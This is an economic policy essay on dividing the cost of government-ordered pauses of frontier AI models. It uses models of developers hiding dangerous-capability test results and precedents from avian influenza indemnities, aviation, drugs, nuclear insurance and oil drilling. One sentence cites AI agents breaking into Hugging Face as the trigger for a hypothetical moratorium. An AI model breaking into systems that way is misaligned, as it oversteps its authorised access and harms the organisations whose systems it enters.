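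In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) treated a change in the law as a business risk like any other and argued that markets usually handle such risks more efficiently than government relief does. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, and companies can buy insurance. Insurers can inspect a company or charge more for a riskier project. In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) gave the example of a government that bans a product after learning that it is harmful. If producers expect no compensation, they invest less in products that are likely to prove harmful, which is the right result.

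Kaplow added that producers would then have a good reason to investigate whether a product is dangerous. His conclusion differs from the calculation at the start of this section because he was describing a rule that also makes producers pay for harm done before the ban. Under that rule, finding a danger early saves the producer money. A developer that faces only a pause, with no liability for harm, loses money by finding a danger. Leaving the whole cost of a pause with developers therefore works better if they also have to pay for the harm their models do, though no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

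A government that never pays for pauses may also order too many. Blume and colleagues use the term "fiscal illusion" for officials' tendency to consider only the costs in their own budget, and found that extra compensation might be needed to correct it. If a pause costs the developer $350 million and prevents $200 million of harm on average, an official who ignores the developer's loss will order it anyway. The official would not order it if the government had to pay the $350 million. However, Kaplow points out that officials who ignore other people's losses may also ignore other people's gains. An agency that had to pay $350 million from its own budget might turn down a pause that would prevent $2 billion of harm.

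### One rate for everyone

A simple model shows why the rate of compensation is hard to choose. In it, the government repays a share *s* of the $350 million to any developer that reports a dangerous capability and pauses. The model's other figures are invented.

A developer that has found such a capability can report it or hide it. Reporting costs the developer the part of the loss that the government doesn't repay. Inspectors catch 30 percent of concealment, and the fine is $500 million, so hiding the finding costs $150 million on average. Reporting pays if:

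(1 − *s*) × $350 million ≤ 0.30 × $500 million, so *s* ≥ 0.57

Before training, the developer can also take precautions that cost $35 million and cut the chance of a pause by 20 percentage points. If it would report any danger it found, the precautions pay if:

0.20 × (1 − *s*) × $350 million ≥ $35 million, so *s* ≤ 0.5

In this example, no single compensation rate leads the developer both to report danger and to take precautions. At 60 percent, it reports, but precautions would save it only $28 million, less than they cost. At a lower rate of 40 percent, it does neither. Precautions would save an honest developer $42 million, but reporting costs $210 million, so the developer does better by hiding the danger. If it plans to hide the danger, precautions save it only $30 million, so it doesn't take them.

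Higher fines or more inspection reduce the rate needed for reporting:

| Chance of catching concealment | Fine | Lowest rate at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $500 million | 86 percent |
| 30 percent | $500 million | 57 percent |
| 35 percent | $500 million | 50 percent |
| 60 percent | $500 million | 14 percent |
| 30 percent | $1 billion | 14 percent |

With a $1 billion fine, any rate from 14 to 50 percent would make both reporting and precautions worthwhile.

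The model also assumes that a developer caught hiding a danger pays only the fine, perhaps because it has already retired the model. If the developer also had to pause without compensation, hiding the danger would cost it an average of 0.30 × $850 million = $255 million. Reporting would then cost less than hiding at any compensation rate above 27 percent, and a single rate could satisfy both limits. The gap between the two limits therefore depends on enforcement being weak or late.

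The FRONTIER Act's fines might be too small. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, breaking the bill's reporting rules would carry a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a court treated a hidden finding as one violation, the maximum fine would be $100 million after 100 days and $500 million after 500 days. At the 100-day maximum, with a 30 percent chance of detection, reporting would pay only if the government repaid at least 91 percent of the loss.

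### Paying for care and prompt reports

Attaching conditions to the payment can solve the problem without a higher fine. Suppose the chance of finding a danger that requires a pause is 30 percent without precautions and 10 percent with them. The table shows the developer's expected cost in millions of dollars, with the cheapest choice in bold.

| Repayment | Careful, reports | Careful, hides | Careless, reports | Careless, hides |
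|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 50 | 105 | **45** |
| 50 percent for any report | 52.5 | 50 | 52.5 | **45** |
| 60 percent for any report | 49 | 50 | **42** | 45 |
| 100 percent for any report | 35 | 50 | **0** | 45 |
| 80 percent, only if careful | **42** | 50 | 105 | 45 |
| 90 percent if careful, 60 percent if not | **38.5** | 50 | 42 | 45 |

If only careful developers that report promptly can receive the payment, it must be at least 71 percent of the loss. This is higher than the 57 percent needed for reporting alone because the developer must also prefer taking precautions and reporting to doing neither.

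Under a strict condition, a developer that skipped the precautions and then found a danger would get nothing for reporting it. It would lose $350 million by reporting but only $150 million on average by hiding the danger. The two-level payment in the last row avoids this problem. Any developer that reports promptly gets 60 percent, which is just enough to make reporting worthwhile, and one that also took the precautions gets 90 percent. If developers respond as the model predicts, the government pays an average of $31.5 million per project.

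The same approach can encourage testing. If the government fully repays every developer that has to pause, testing still leaves a developer worse off by the $5 million cost of the test, because it would get the same compensation if someone else found the danger. If only developers that ran the required tests can receive the 90 percent payment, testing costs a developer $15.5 million on average in the example at the start of this section, compared with $31.5 million for not testing.

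How officials calculate the loss also affects developers' incentives. Kaplow notes that flood insurance could pay according to how high the water rose instead of how much damage it did, so owners would still gain from protecting their buildings. Similarly, a fixed sum for each day of an AI pause would give the developer a reason to find other work for its chips, whereas repaying its actual losses would not. But if the fixed payments totaled $315 million and the developer cut its loss to $200 million, it would make $115 million from the pause. That profit might make a developer whose product was running late want to find a dangerous capability.

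### Avian influenza

Governments face a similar problem with livestock disease, where they want farmers both to prevent infections and to report them. Gramig, Horan and Wolf (2008), in *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection*, show that a farmer has no reason to pay for prevention if the government covers every loss. They propose using fines to encourage reporting and setting the indemnity to encourage care. Farmers would generally receive less when inspectors found more of the herd infected, because a widespread infection suggests less care. Gramig, Horan and Wolf warn that this approach could work badly for very contagious diseases such as avian influenza, which can infect careful farms too.

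Fraser (2016), in *Compensation Payments and Animal Disease*, asked whether a single payment could lead farmers both to take precautions against disease and to report it. In his main example, a farmer can secretly sell diseased animals for half their healthy value, with a 10 percent chance of being caught. The farmer takes precautions and reports disease if the payment is about 45 to 50 percent of the healthy value, but hides the disease if it is lower and skips the precautions if it is higher. This range is even narrower for farmers who worry less about risk, so an agency would need very good information to choose the right figure.

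These models can be compared with a real program in the United States. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, pays farmers for birds and eggs that officials order destroyed because of highly pathogenic avian influenza, with payments based on standard market values. Sentient Media quotes the program's two aims, to "encourage prompt reporting" and to "incentivize private biosecurity investment", which covers measures such as disinfecting equipment and keeping wild birds away from feed.

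APHIS doesn't pay for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who waits to report loses money. If hens were worth $15 each, a farmer would receive $1.425 million by reporting while 95,000 were alive, but only $600,000 if 40,000 were left. APHIS also covers the cost of killing and disposing of the birds and cleaning the barns. The costs it lists don't include income lost while the barns are empty.

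At first, farmers didn't need a biosecurity plan to get compensation for avian influenza. *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza*, a notice in the Federal Register (2024), reports that after the outbreak of 2014–15, APHIS concluded that poor biosecurity had let the virus into some commercial farms. From 2016, larger farms had to state that they had a biosecurity plan and were following it, and from 2018, state officials had to audit the plans at least every two years. The audits relied on documents, and according to the campaign group Farm Forward (2025), no farm failed one in three years.

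A new outbreak began in 2022, and by November 2024 the government had paid $1.25 billion in indemnity and compensation. The 67 commercial sites infected at least twice, including 19 infected three or more times, had received about $227 million in indemnity. APHIS acknowledged that its rules didn't give farmers in high-risk areas enough reason to maintain biosecurity.

On December 31, 2024, APHIS tightened its conditions for indemnity. To stay eligible, a previously infected farm must now pass an audit, normally in person, before it restocks, and then a video audit every six months until its state is free of the disease. Farms in the buffer zone, usually 3 to 10 kilometers from an infected site, need an audit before they bring in new birds. APHIS also does not pay for birds that a farmer moves into the zone closest to an infection if they catch the disease before the restrictions end or within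 14 days afterward. Smaller farms are exempt from the audits, but more than 97 percent of turkeys and 99 percent of broiler chickens live on farms above the size limits.

There is some evidence that indemnities made farmers careless, but it is weak. Moral hazard would lead to repeat infections, but so would having farms in bad locations. For egg farms, the biggest risk factor was being inside an existing control area, and APHIS accepts that even perfect biosecurity can fail. APHIS also found that none of the previously infected farms that volunteered for audits were reinfected within 180 days of the audit and restocking. That is encouraging, but farmers who volunteer for audits may be more careful anyway.

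The effect of indemnities on reporting is even harder to measure, because successful concealment leaves no record. Fraser describes a 1999 study by Bicknell and colleagues that modeled tuberculosis in New Zealand livestock. It predicted that ending compensation would lead farmers to do more to control the disease within their herds, but also to test less. This is a prediction, not an observation of what farmers did, but the conflict is close to the one an AI developer would face.

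### Concealment is easier for AI developers

A farmer can't easily hide thousands of dead birds. A laboratory can confirm the virus, and the infection may spread to a neighbor who reports it. Officials take samples from flocks in control areas, typically every five to seven days. By contrast, a dangerous capability in an unreleased model may leave no sign outside the company. The only evidence may be a few log files, and a developer that chooses a weak test may never create them.

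The 30 percent chance of catching concealment may therefore be much too high for AI. If it were 5 percent, a $500 million fine would cost a dishonest developer only $25 million on average, and reporting would pay only if the government covered at least 93 percent of the loss. For 50 percent coverage to be enough, the fine would have to be $3.5 billion. Even if inspectors found the logs, the developer could plausibly claim that the result was inconclusive, since METR got three very different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol.

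Better access would help, and the FRONTIER Act would let the outside assessors of very large developers see unredacted records at any time. A law could also require developers to register each dangerous-capability test before running it and to save the results in storage they can't alter. A missing result would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove the developer knew about a danger.

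Delaying a report also costs a developer less than it costs a farmer, because infected birds die while a model can keep earning money. The law would therefore have to penalize delay, perhaps by reducing the developer's compensation for each day between the finding and the report.

Precautions may be the hardest condition to check. Poultry auditors compare each farm's plan with 14 established principles, and they have hundreds of infected farms to learn from. Even so, APHIS didn't require visual inspections until the end of 2024. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and nobody has shown which precautions would cut the chance of a pause by 20 points. An authority could start by tying compensation to things it can verify, such as whether the developer ran a required test on schedule and reported the result within 72 hours. It could add precautions as a condition once it had evidence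 of which ones worked.

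## Ways to divide the cost

A legislature could leave the loss from a pause with the developer, compensate the developer with money, or offer compensation in another form. If it chooses to pay money, the legislature must also decide where the money comes from. Each option has a precedent in another industry.

| Scheme | Who pays | When | Closest precedent | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The paused developer and its investors | During the pause | Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX | Gives the developer a reason to hide a danger |
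| Public pays by contract | The agency that bought the work | After the stop, through a higher price | US stop-work clause | Covers only work for the government |
| Payment in time | Customers or rivals | Later, sometimes by years | Patent extensions for drugs | AI models go out of date too quickly |
| Industry pool | All frontier developers | Before a pause through premiums, or after it through a levy | Nuclear operators' mutual insurer | Few members, who may all have to stop at once |
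| Aid to bystanders | Whoever caused the stop, or the public | Months or years later | BP's fund for idled rig workers | Hard to decide who qualifies |

### The developer pays

The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, and let it fly again 20 months later, in November 2020. Boeing bore its own losses and compensated its customers for part of theirs. By January 2020 it expected the grounding to cost more than $18 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines, some of it in forms other than cash. Southwest Airlines estimated that the grounding cut its 2019 operating income by $828 million, and Boeing agreed to cover part of that.

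Boeing has also paid when nobody was hurt. It stopped delivering its 787 in May 2021 because of production defects, and in the last quarter of that year it recorded a $3.5 billion loss on the aircraft, partly for compensation to waiting customers.

Airlines had strong bargaining power to demand this money because they had contracts for aircraft worth tens of millions of dollars each, and Boeing wanted them to buy more. Most of an AI developer's customers have much less, so in AI "developer pays" would probably mean that the developer and its customers each bear their own losses, unless the law required refunds.

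The scheme is cheap to run and gives a company a strong reason to build a safe product. It worked reasonably well for the Boeing 737 MAX because the crashes were public, but an AI developer may be able to hide a danger.

### The public pays through a contract

When the US government hires a company, it can reserve the right to stop the work. The standard clause, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Stop-Work Order* (1989), lets the contracting officer halt all or part of the work for up to 90 days without a finding of danger. The contractor must stop at once and take reasonable steps to keep its costs down. Before the 90 days end, the officer must cancel the order or end the contract for that work. The regulation's *Suspension of Work, Stop-Work Orders, and Government Delay of Work* allows an extension only if the contractor agrees. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of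 Commerce could renew a 90-day order against the developer's wishes.

If work resumes and the stop has raised the contractor's costs or the time it needs, the officer must adjust the price, the delivery date or both. The contractor normally has 30 days after the stop ends to request the adjustment.

Suppose the government has hired a developer to train a model for $1 billion and orders a 60-day stop after a worrying test. The chips cost $80 million over that time, but the developer finds other work for 70 percent of them, which leaves $24 million. Restarting costs another $3 million. The developer could ask for $27 million and a later delivery date. It couldn't claim for lost sales of a commercial product it had hoped to sell to other customers in the meantime.

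The clause doesn't distinguish between real dangers and false alarms. Even if the government ends the contract because the contractor failed to perform, it must allow reasonable costs that resulted from the stop-work order. A careless developer could therefore recover the costs of the stop, though it might owe the government money for breaking the contract.

One advantage is that the agency ordering the stop knows it will be billed for the delay, so it has a reason to finish its tests quickly. The government already uses the clause for research, as in its contract for Brookhaven National Laboratory. But frontier developers mostly train models at their own expense and sell the government access afterward. Stopping work under such a sales contract would cut off the government's access without stopping the training run. To use the clause more widely, the government would have to help fund training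 projects from an early stage, and taxpayers would then share the risk that a model simply turned out badly.

### Payment in time

US law lets drug companies recover some of the patent life they lose while waiting for approval. Since 1984 a company has been able to extend one patent on a new drug by half the time it spent on clinical testing after the patent was granted, plus all the time regulators spent on the final review. The extension can't exceed five years or leave the company with more than 14 years of patent protection after approval. Regulators subtract any time when the company wasn't working diligently.

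If testing takes six years and review takes one, the patent extension is four years (half the testing time plus the full review time). A safety hold that lengthens testing by a year adds six months to the extension, provided the caps don't apply. The company therefore shares the cost of the delay with patients and insurers, who pay later because cheaper copies of the drug take longer to reach the market.

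AI has no close equivalent. Developers protect their weights mainly by keeping them secret, and secrecy has no expiry date to postpone. An extra year at the end of a model's life would be worth very little anyway. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter covered by its prospectus.

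After a false alarm, a better way for an AI authority to compensate the developer might be to move its next model to the front of the line for testing. US drug regulators similarly give some companies that develop treatments for neglected diseases a voucher for quicker review of another drug, and the companies may sell the voucher. One sold for $350 million in 2015, though many others have sold for much less. Earlier testing would be reasonable as long as the tests stayed the same, but shortening a waiting period would be a bad form of compensation because the next model might be the dangerous one.

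Rivals could also share the delay by pausing too. The developer that failed the test would then keep its place, which is part of the appeal of the coordinated scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests how much the fear of losing a lead may matter. In its calibrated model, three competing labs get through the takeoff period, when AI advances fastest, in 18 months. Under a shared rule, they would take 69 months. The model covers a long race, so these figures don't measure the effect of a six-week pause.

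Requiring rivals to pause too is an expensive way to protect one company. In the earlier example, a pause cost the developer $350 million in idle computing and perhaps $510 million in lost profit. If four rivals of the same size also had to pause, they would waste another $1.4 billion of computing to save the first developer at most $510 million. That may be worthwhile if the rivals' models are probably dangerous too, but it makes little sense if the only purpose is to compensate the first developer.

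### An industry pool

Frontier developers could pay into a fund that compensates whichever of them has to pause. US nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, utilities set up a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, to help pay for replacement electricity when an accident shuts down a reactor for a long time. Typical policies have paid up to $4.5 million a week after a waiting period of about 12 weeks. If claims exceed the insurer's funds, it can require its members to pay more.

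Nuclear insurance generally pays for a shutdown only if the plant has been accidentally damaged, so a regulator's order alone doesn't trigger a payment. An insurance pool for AI pauses would have to pay when a regulator orders a pause, even without such damage.

A pool of AI developers would have few members, so its claims would be hard to predict. Suppose each member has a 5 percent chance of a pause in any year, independent of the others. A pool with 100 members would average five claims a year, give or take about two. A pool with five members would average one claim every four years, but it might have two in one year or none for a decade. The typical yearly variation is almost twice the average for the small pool and less than half the average for the large one. A small pool therefore needs large reserves or members that can pay at short notice. The leading developers are rich enough to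 do either for a $350 million claim.

Simultaneous pauses are a more serious problem. An incident at one developer could lead officials to stop them all, a possibility Anthropic raises in its prospectus. If five members each lost $350 million at once, the pool would owe $1.75 billion and would have to collect it from the same five companies. Mutual insurance can therefore spread the cost of a pause at one developer, but in a moratorium it would only move money among the members.

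Developers that shared the cost of pauses would still be competitors. Each would have a reason to inspect the others' precautions, since it would share the cost of their mistakes, but none would want a rival's inspectors in its laboratory. Independent staff could do the inspections. Even then, developers would be sending money to a rival that might use it to overtake them.

### Proposals made for AI

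Researchers and insurers have suggested several pools for AI, but these would cover the harm that models do, not the cost of a pause. There seems to be no established proposal for dividing that cost.

An article in Lawfare proposes making frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them couldn't afford to cover, modeled on the state associations that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that extreme risks might require a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and government support. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors an insurance mandate that encourages developers to form a mutual or a specialized insurer. The mandate would exclude pure captives, which are owned by the one company they insure and so don't spread the risk.

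The proposals differ on why insurance is necessary. According to the Lawfare article, developers spend too little on safety partly because they could not pay for a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little evidence that the major developers have this problem in its traditional form, and argues that other distortions matter more. Both could be right, since a company with more than $100 billion can pay for nearly any ordinary accident but not for a disaster that costs trillions.

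Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, point to the mutual fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. It encouraged members to build with brick and helped spread ways of preventing fires. Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the three have since proposed a mutual insurer that the AI labs would own and that would also enforce safety standards.

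Private insurers are far from able to cover the largest risks. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the world's biggest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

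Insurance against harm could still help pay for pauses. Marine policies have long contained a "sue and labor" clause, under which the insurer repays the reasonable costs of preventing a covered loss, such as hiring a tug to keep a ship off the rocks. Similarly, an insurer could pay a developer to stop a dangerous model if this cost less than the claims it expected to avoid. If a $350 million pause lowered the chance of a disaster by five percentage points, the insurer would gain only if its policy covered more than $7 billion. With a limit of $50 million, the pause would save it $2.5 million.

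Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the industry. Investors in such a bond earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for extreme AI risks. A bond could instead cover a pause, paying the developer a fixed sum if a stop order lasted more than, say, 30 days. This event is easy to verify, but investors would worry that the developer could influence it, since a developer with a late product might welcome a stop order.

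The government could also pay first and recover the money later. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends adapting the federal terrorism insurance program set up after the September 11 attacks. Under that program, the government shares very large insured losses and can recover some of its spending through a charge on policyholders. A similar program for pauses would get money to developers quickly and let the industry repay it over several years, even if every developer had stopped at once.

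### When the stop hits bystanders

The closest precedent for an industry-wide pause after one company's accident is the 2010 US moratorium on deepwater drilling. On April 20 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. The well, which BP operated, spilled oil for 87 days.

In late May the Interior Department suspended drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. The order stopped work on 33 exploratory wells, none of which had leaked, but let existing wells keep producing. The department's safety report gave the impression that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium, but they had reviewed only the report's safety recommendations, and several of them objected.

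Companies that supplied the rigs sued. On June 22 a federal judge in New Orleans blocked the moratorium because the department hadn't adequately explained why one rig's failure justified stopping all the others. An appeals court declined to restore it while the case continued. On July 12 the department withdrew the order and issued a new one with a longer explanation. It was based on the type of equipment in use rather than the depth of the water, but it stopped much the same drilling. The department lifted the new order on October 12, about seven weeks early.

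The judge later held the department in contempt for reissuing the ban, but the appeals court reversed that ruling in 2012. Drilling didn't resume at once, because companies had to meet new safety rules. At the end of February 2011, the department approved the first new deepwater well of the kind it had suspended.

The government estimated in September 2010 that the moratorium had temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs in the region. BP had already agreed in June, under pressure from the White House, to provide $100 million for rig workers who lost their jobs because of the moratorium, separate from the $20 billion it set aside for damage from the spill. A local foundation gave out grants of $3,000 to $30,000. At first, fewer workers applied than expected, partly because many rig owners had kept their crews on the payroll.

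Businesses had less success recovering their losses. BP's main settlement with private claimants in 2012 excluded losses from the moratorium. In 2016 a federal judge rejected a group of test claims against BP under the Oil Pollution Act. He reasoned that the government had stopped the other rigs because their own wells might leak, so BP's oil hadn't caused the losses. The government let some oil companies apply to extend their drilling leases by a year, which could help a company whose lease was about to expire but not a supplier that had already lost work.

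An AI moratorium could leave bystanders in a similar position. Suppose officials had stopped every developer after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the judge's reasoning, Google and Anthropic would have had weak claims against OpenAI, because officials would have been worried about their models too. OpenAI might have agreed to help the people worst affected, but only if the government had enough leverage to insist.

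A law could set up a fund in advance instead. It should probably give priority to those with little protection, such as temporary workers who rate a model's answers and small companies whose products depend on the model. Highly paid engineers would need the money less. The BP fund also suggests that officials should find out who has lost income before deciding the fund's size.

### Investors, lenders and cloud companies

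Shareholders in AI companies can hardly claim that a pause would surprise them. Anthropic's prospectus contained 93 pages of risk factors. In it, the company warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Investors still reportedly ordered six times as many shares as the company was offering, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. If they paid less for their shares because of that risk, free government coverage of it later would give them a windfall.

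Orders that officials issue unlawfully or to punish a company are an exception. Investors might anticipate these too, but making the government pay for the resulting delay would discourage abuse.

The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* describes limited liability, which caps shareholders' losses, as a privilege the state grants. On this view, the public already bears the worst of the risk, so it shouldn't also have to protect shareholders from the cost of reducing that risk.

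A law can't easily compensate a developer without helping its shareholders, since they own the company. The government could ask for something in return, such as the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Taxpayers would gain if the shares later rose above that price. The US Treasury received such rights when it supported airlines during the pandemic.

Lenders don't share in the profits if a model succeeds, but they charge for the risk they take. thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade and that its riskier debt yields about 8.5 percent. Paying lenders directly would also do little to encourage reporting, because the developer decides whether to report a danger and would still bear its own loss. If a long pause threatened to bankrupt an otherwise sound developer, a government loan to the developer would protect its lenders too, and the developer would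 have to repay it.

Because cloud contracts often require minimum payments, compensating a developer for idle computing may in effect pay its cloud provider. This would be particularly awkward for Anthropic because, as Yeni Şafak points out, Google and Amazon are its shareholders and suppliers and also resell its models. Google could be paid in full with public money while its own models won customers from Anthropic.

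Congress could require new computing contracts to suspend minimum payments during a stop order and add the lost time at the end. The supplier could rent the chips to someone else in the meantime, and the developer would pay only for those that stayed idle. This would leave a smaller loss to divide. It would also give the developer less reason to fear a pause, because its fixed commitments create what the Common Dreams article calls a "powerful incentive against any pause".

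Smaller suppliers would find a suspension of payments harder to absorb. According to thezvi, Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting chips from Nscale and Lambda. Suppliers of their size may depend heavily on a few customers to repay their debts. The suspension could therefore have a time limit, perhaps 90 days, after which the developer would have to resume payments.

### One pause under three schemes

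The cost of the same $350 million pause can fall on very different people. In the table, the developer always reports its finding promptly. The pool has five equal members, including the paused developer. It covers 75 percent of the loss and afterward collects that money from its members in equal shares. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Scheme | Outcome | Paused developer | Other four developers | Taxpayers |
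|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | Danger confirmed | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer pays | False alarm | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| Public pays for false alarms | Danger confirmed | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| Public pays for false alarms | False alarm | 0 | 0 | 350 |
| Industry pool | Danger confirmed | 140 | 210 | 0 |
| Industry pool | False alarm | 140 | 210 | 0 |

In the pool, the developer bears the $87.5 million that isn't covered and also contributes $52.5 million to its own claim, which is another disadvantage of having so few members. If hiding a danger costs the developer $150 million on average, as in the earlier example, a pool of five has to cover at least 71 percent of the loss to make reporting worthwhile, compared with 57 percent for a public fund.

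The table leaves out tax deductions, which could shift some of the developers' share to taxpayers.

Paying developers only for false alarms would discourage them from reporting the models that worry them most, even though it sounds like the fairest rule. A developer that thinks its model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous expects to lose $70 million by reporting, so it reports. One that thinks the chance is 80 percent expects to lose $280 million, so it does better by hiding the result. Reporting stops being worthwhile at about 43 percent, so many of the reports officials received would be about harmless models.

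The rule would also lead to disputes over whether an alarm was false and give officials a financial reason to find danger. The pool avoids both problems by paying the same amount whether or not the danger was real.

If 32 percent of models that fail a test are dangerous, as in the earlier example, taxpayers would pay for the delays to the other 68 percent. That comes to an average of $238 million per pause.

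### What would be fair

In 1972 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, adopted the polluter-pays principle, under which polluters should pay for the measures that authorities require to prevent pollution. A factory, for example, pays for its own filters even if its smoke has not yet made anyone ill. Applied to AI, the principle would make the developer pay for a pause, because the developer chose to build a model that might be dangerous and would have kept the profits.

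This argument is strongest when tests confirm the danger. The developer may even gain more from the pause than it loses. If its model had a 30 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage for which it would have been liable, the pause saved it $300 million on average, which is most of what the pause cost. Compensating it as well would be close to paying it not to harm people.

The case for public payment is that a pause protects millions of people who have no stake in the developer, so by the reasoning behind takings law, they should share its cost. Spread across the US population, $350 million is about $1 per person. But much of the benefit would go to people in other countries, who would pay nothing.

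The polluter-pays principle is less convincing for a false alarm, because there was no pollution to prevent. But people often bear the cost of reasonable checks that find nothing. Police don't compensate sober drivers for the time a breath test takes. Drivers accept this because the test is short, anyone may have to take one, and everyone gets safer roads. A six-week pause is much longer and falls on one of only a handful of companies. That developer still benefits from the system, since a disaster at a rival could lead to much harsher rules for everyone.

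The cost could also be divided according to fault, with the public paying more if the developer had taken proper care and less if it hadn't, whatever the tests eventually showed. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering whether to require developers to take reasonable precautions. Reuters couldn't determine what would count as "reasonable". If Congress defined the term, officials could use the same standard to set a developer's compensation. Judging care is difficult, but officials may never learn how dangerous the capability was, and evidence about what the developer did before the pause is available from the start.

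Australia avoids some of these arguments by agreeing on shares in advance. Under a 2002 agreement, its governments and livestock industries divide the cost of responding to outbreaks according to who benefits from controlling the disease. Governments pay the full cost for diseases that mainly threaten the public. For other diseases they pay 80, 50 or 20 percent, and their share is smaller the more the harm is limited to farmers' income. The industries can repay their part through a levy after the outbreak.

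A similar agreement for AI might have the public pay a larger share for pauses over biological weapons, which threaten everyone, and developers pay more when the main danger is to their own customers. The fairness of this split is debatable, because a polluter-pays rule would charge developers most for the worst dangers. But the agreement would at least settle who pays before anyone knew which developer would have to stop.
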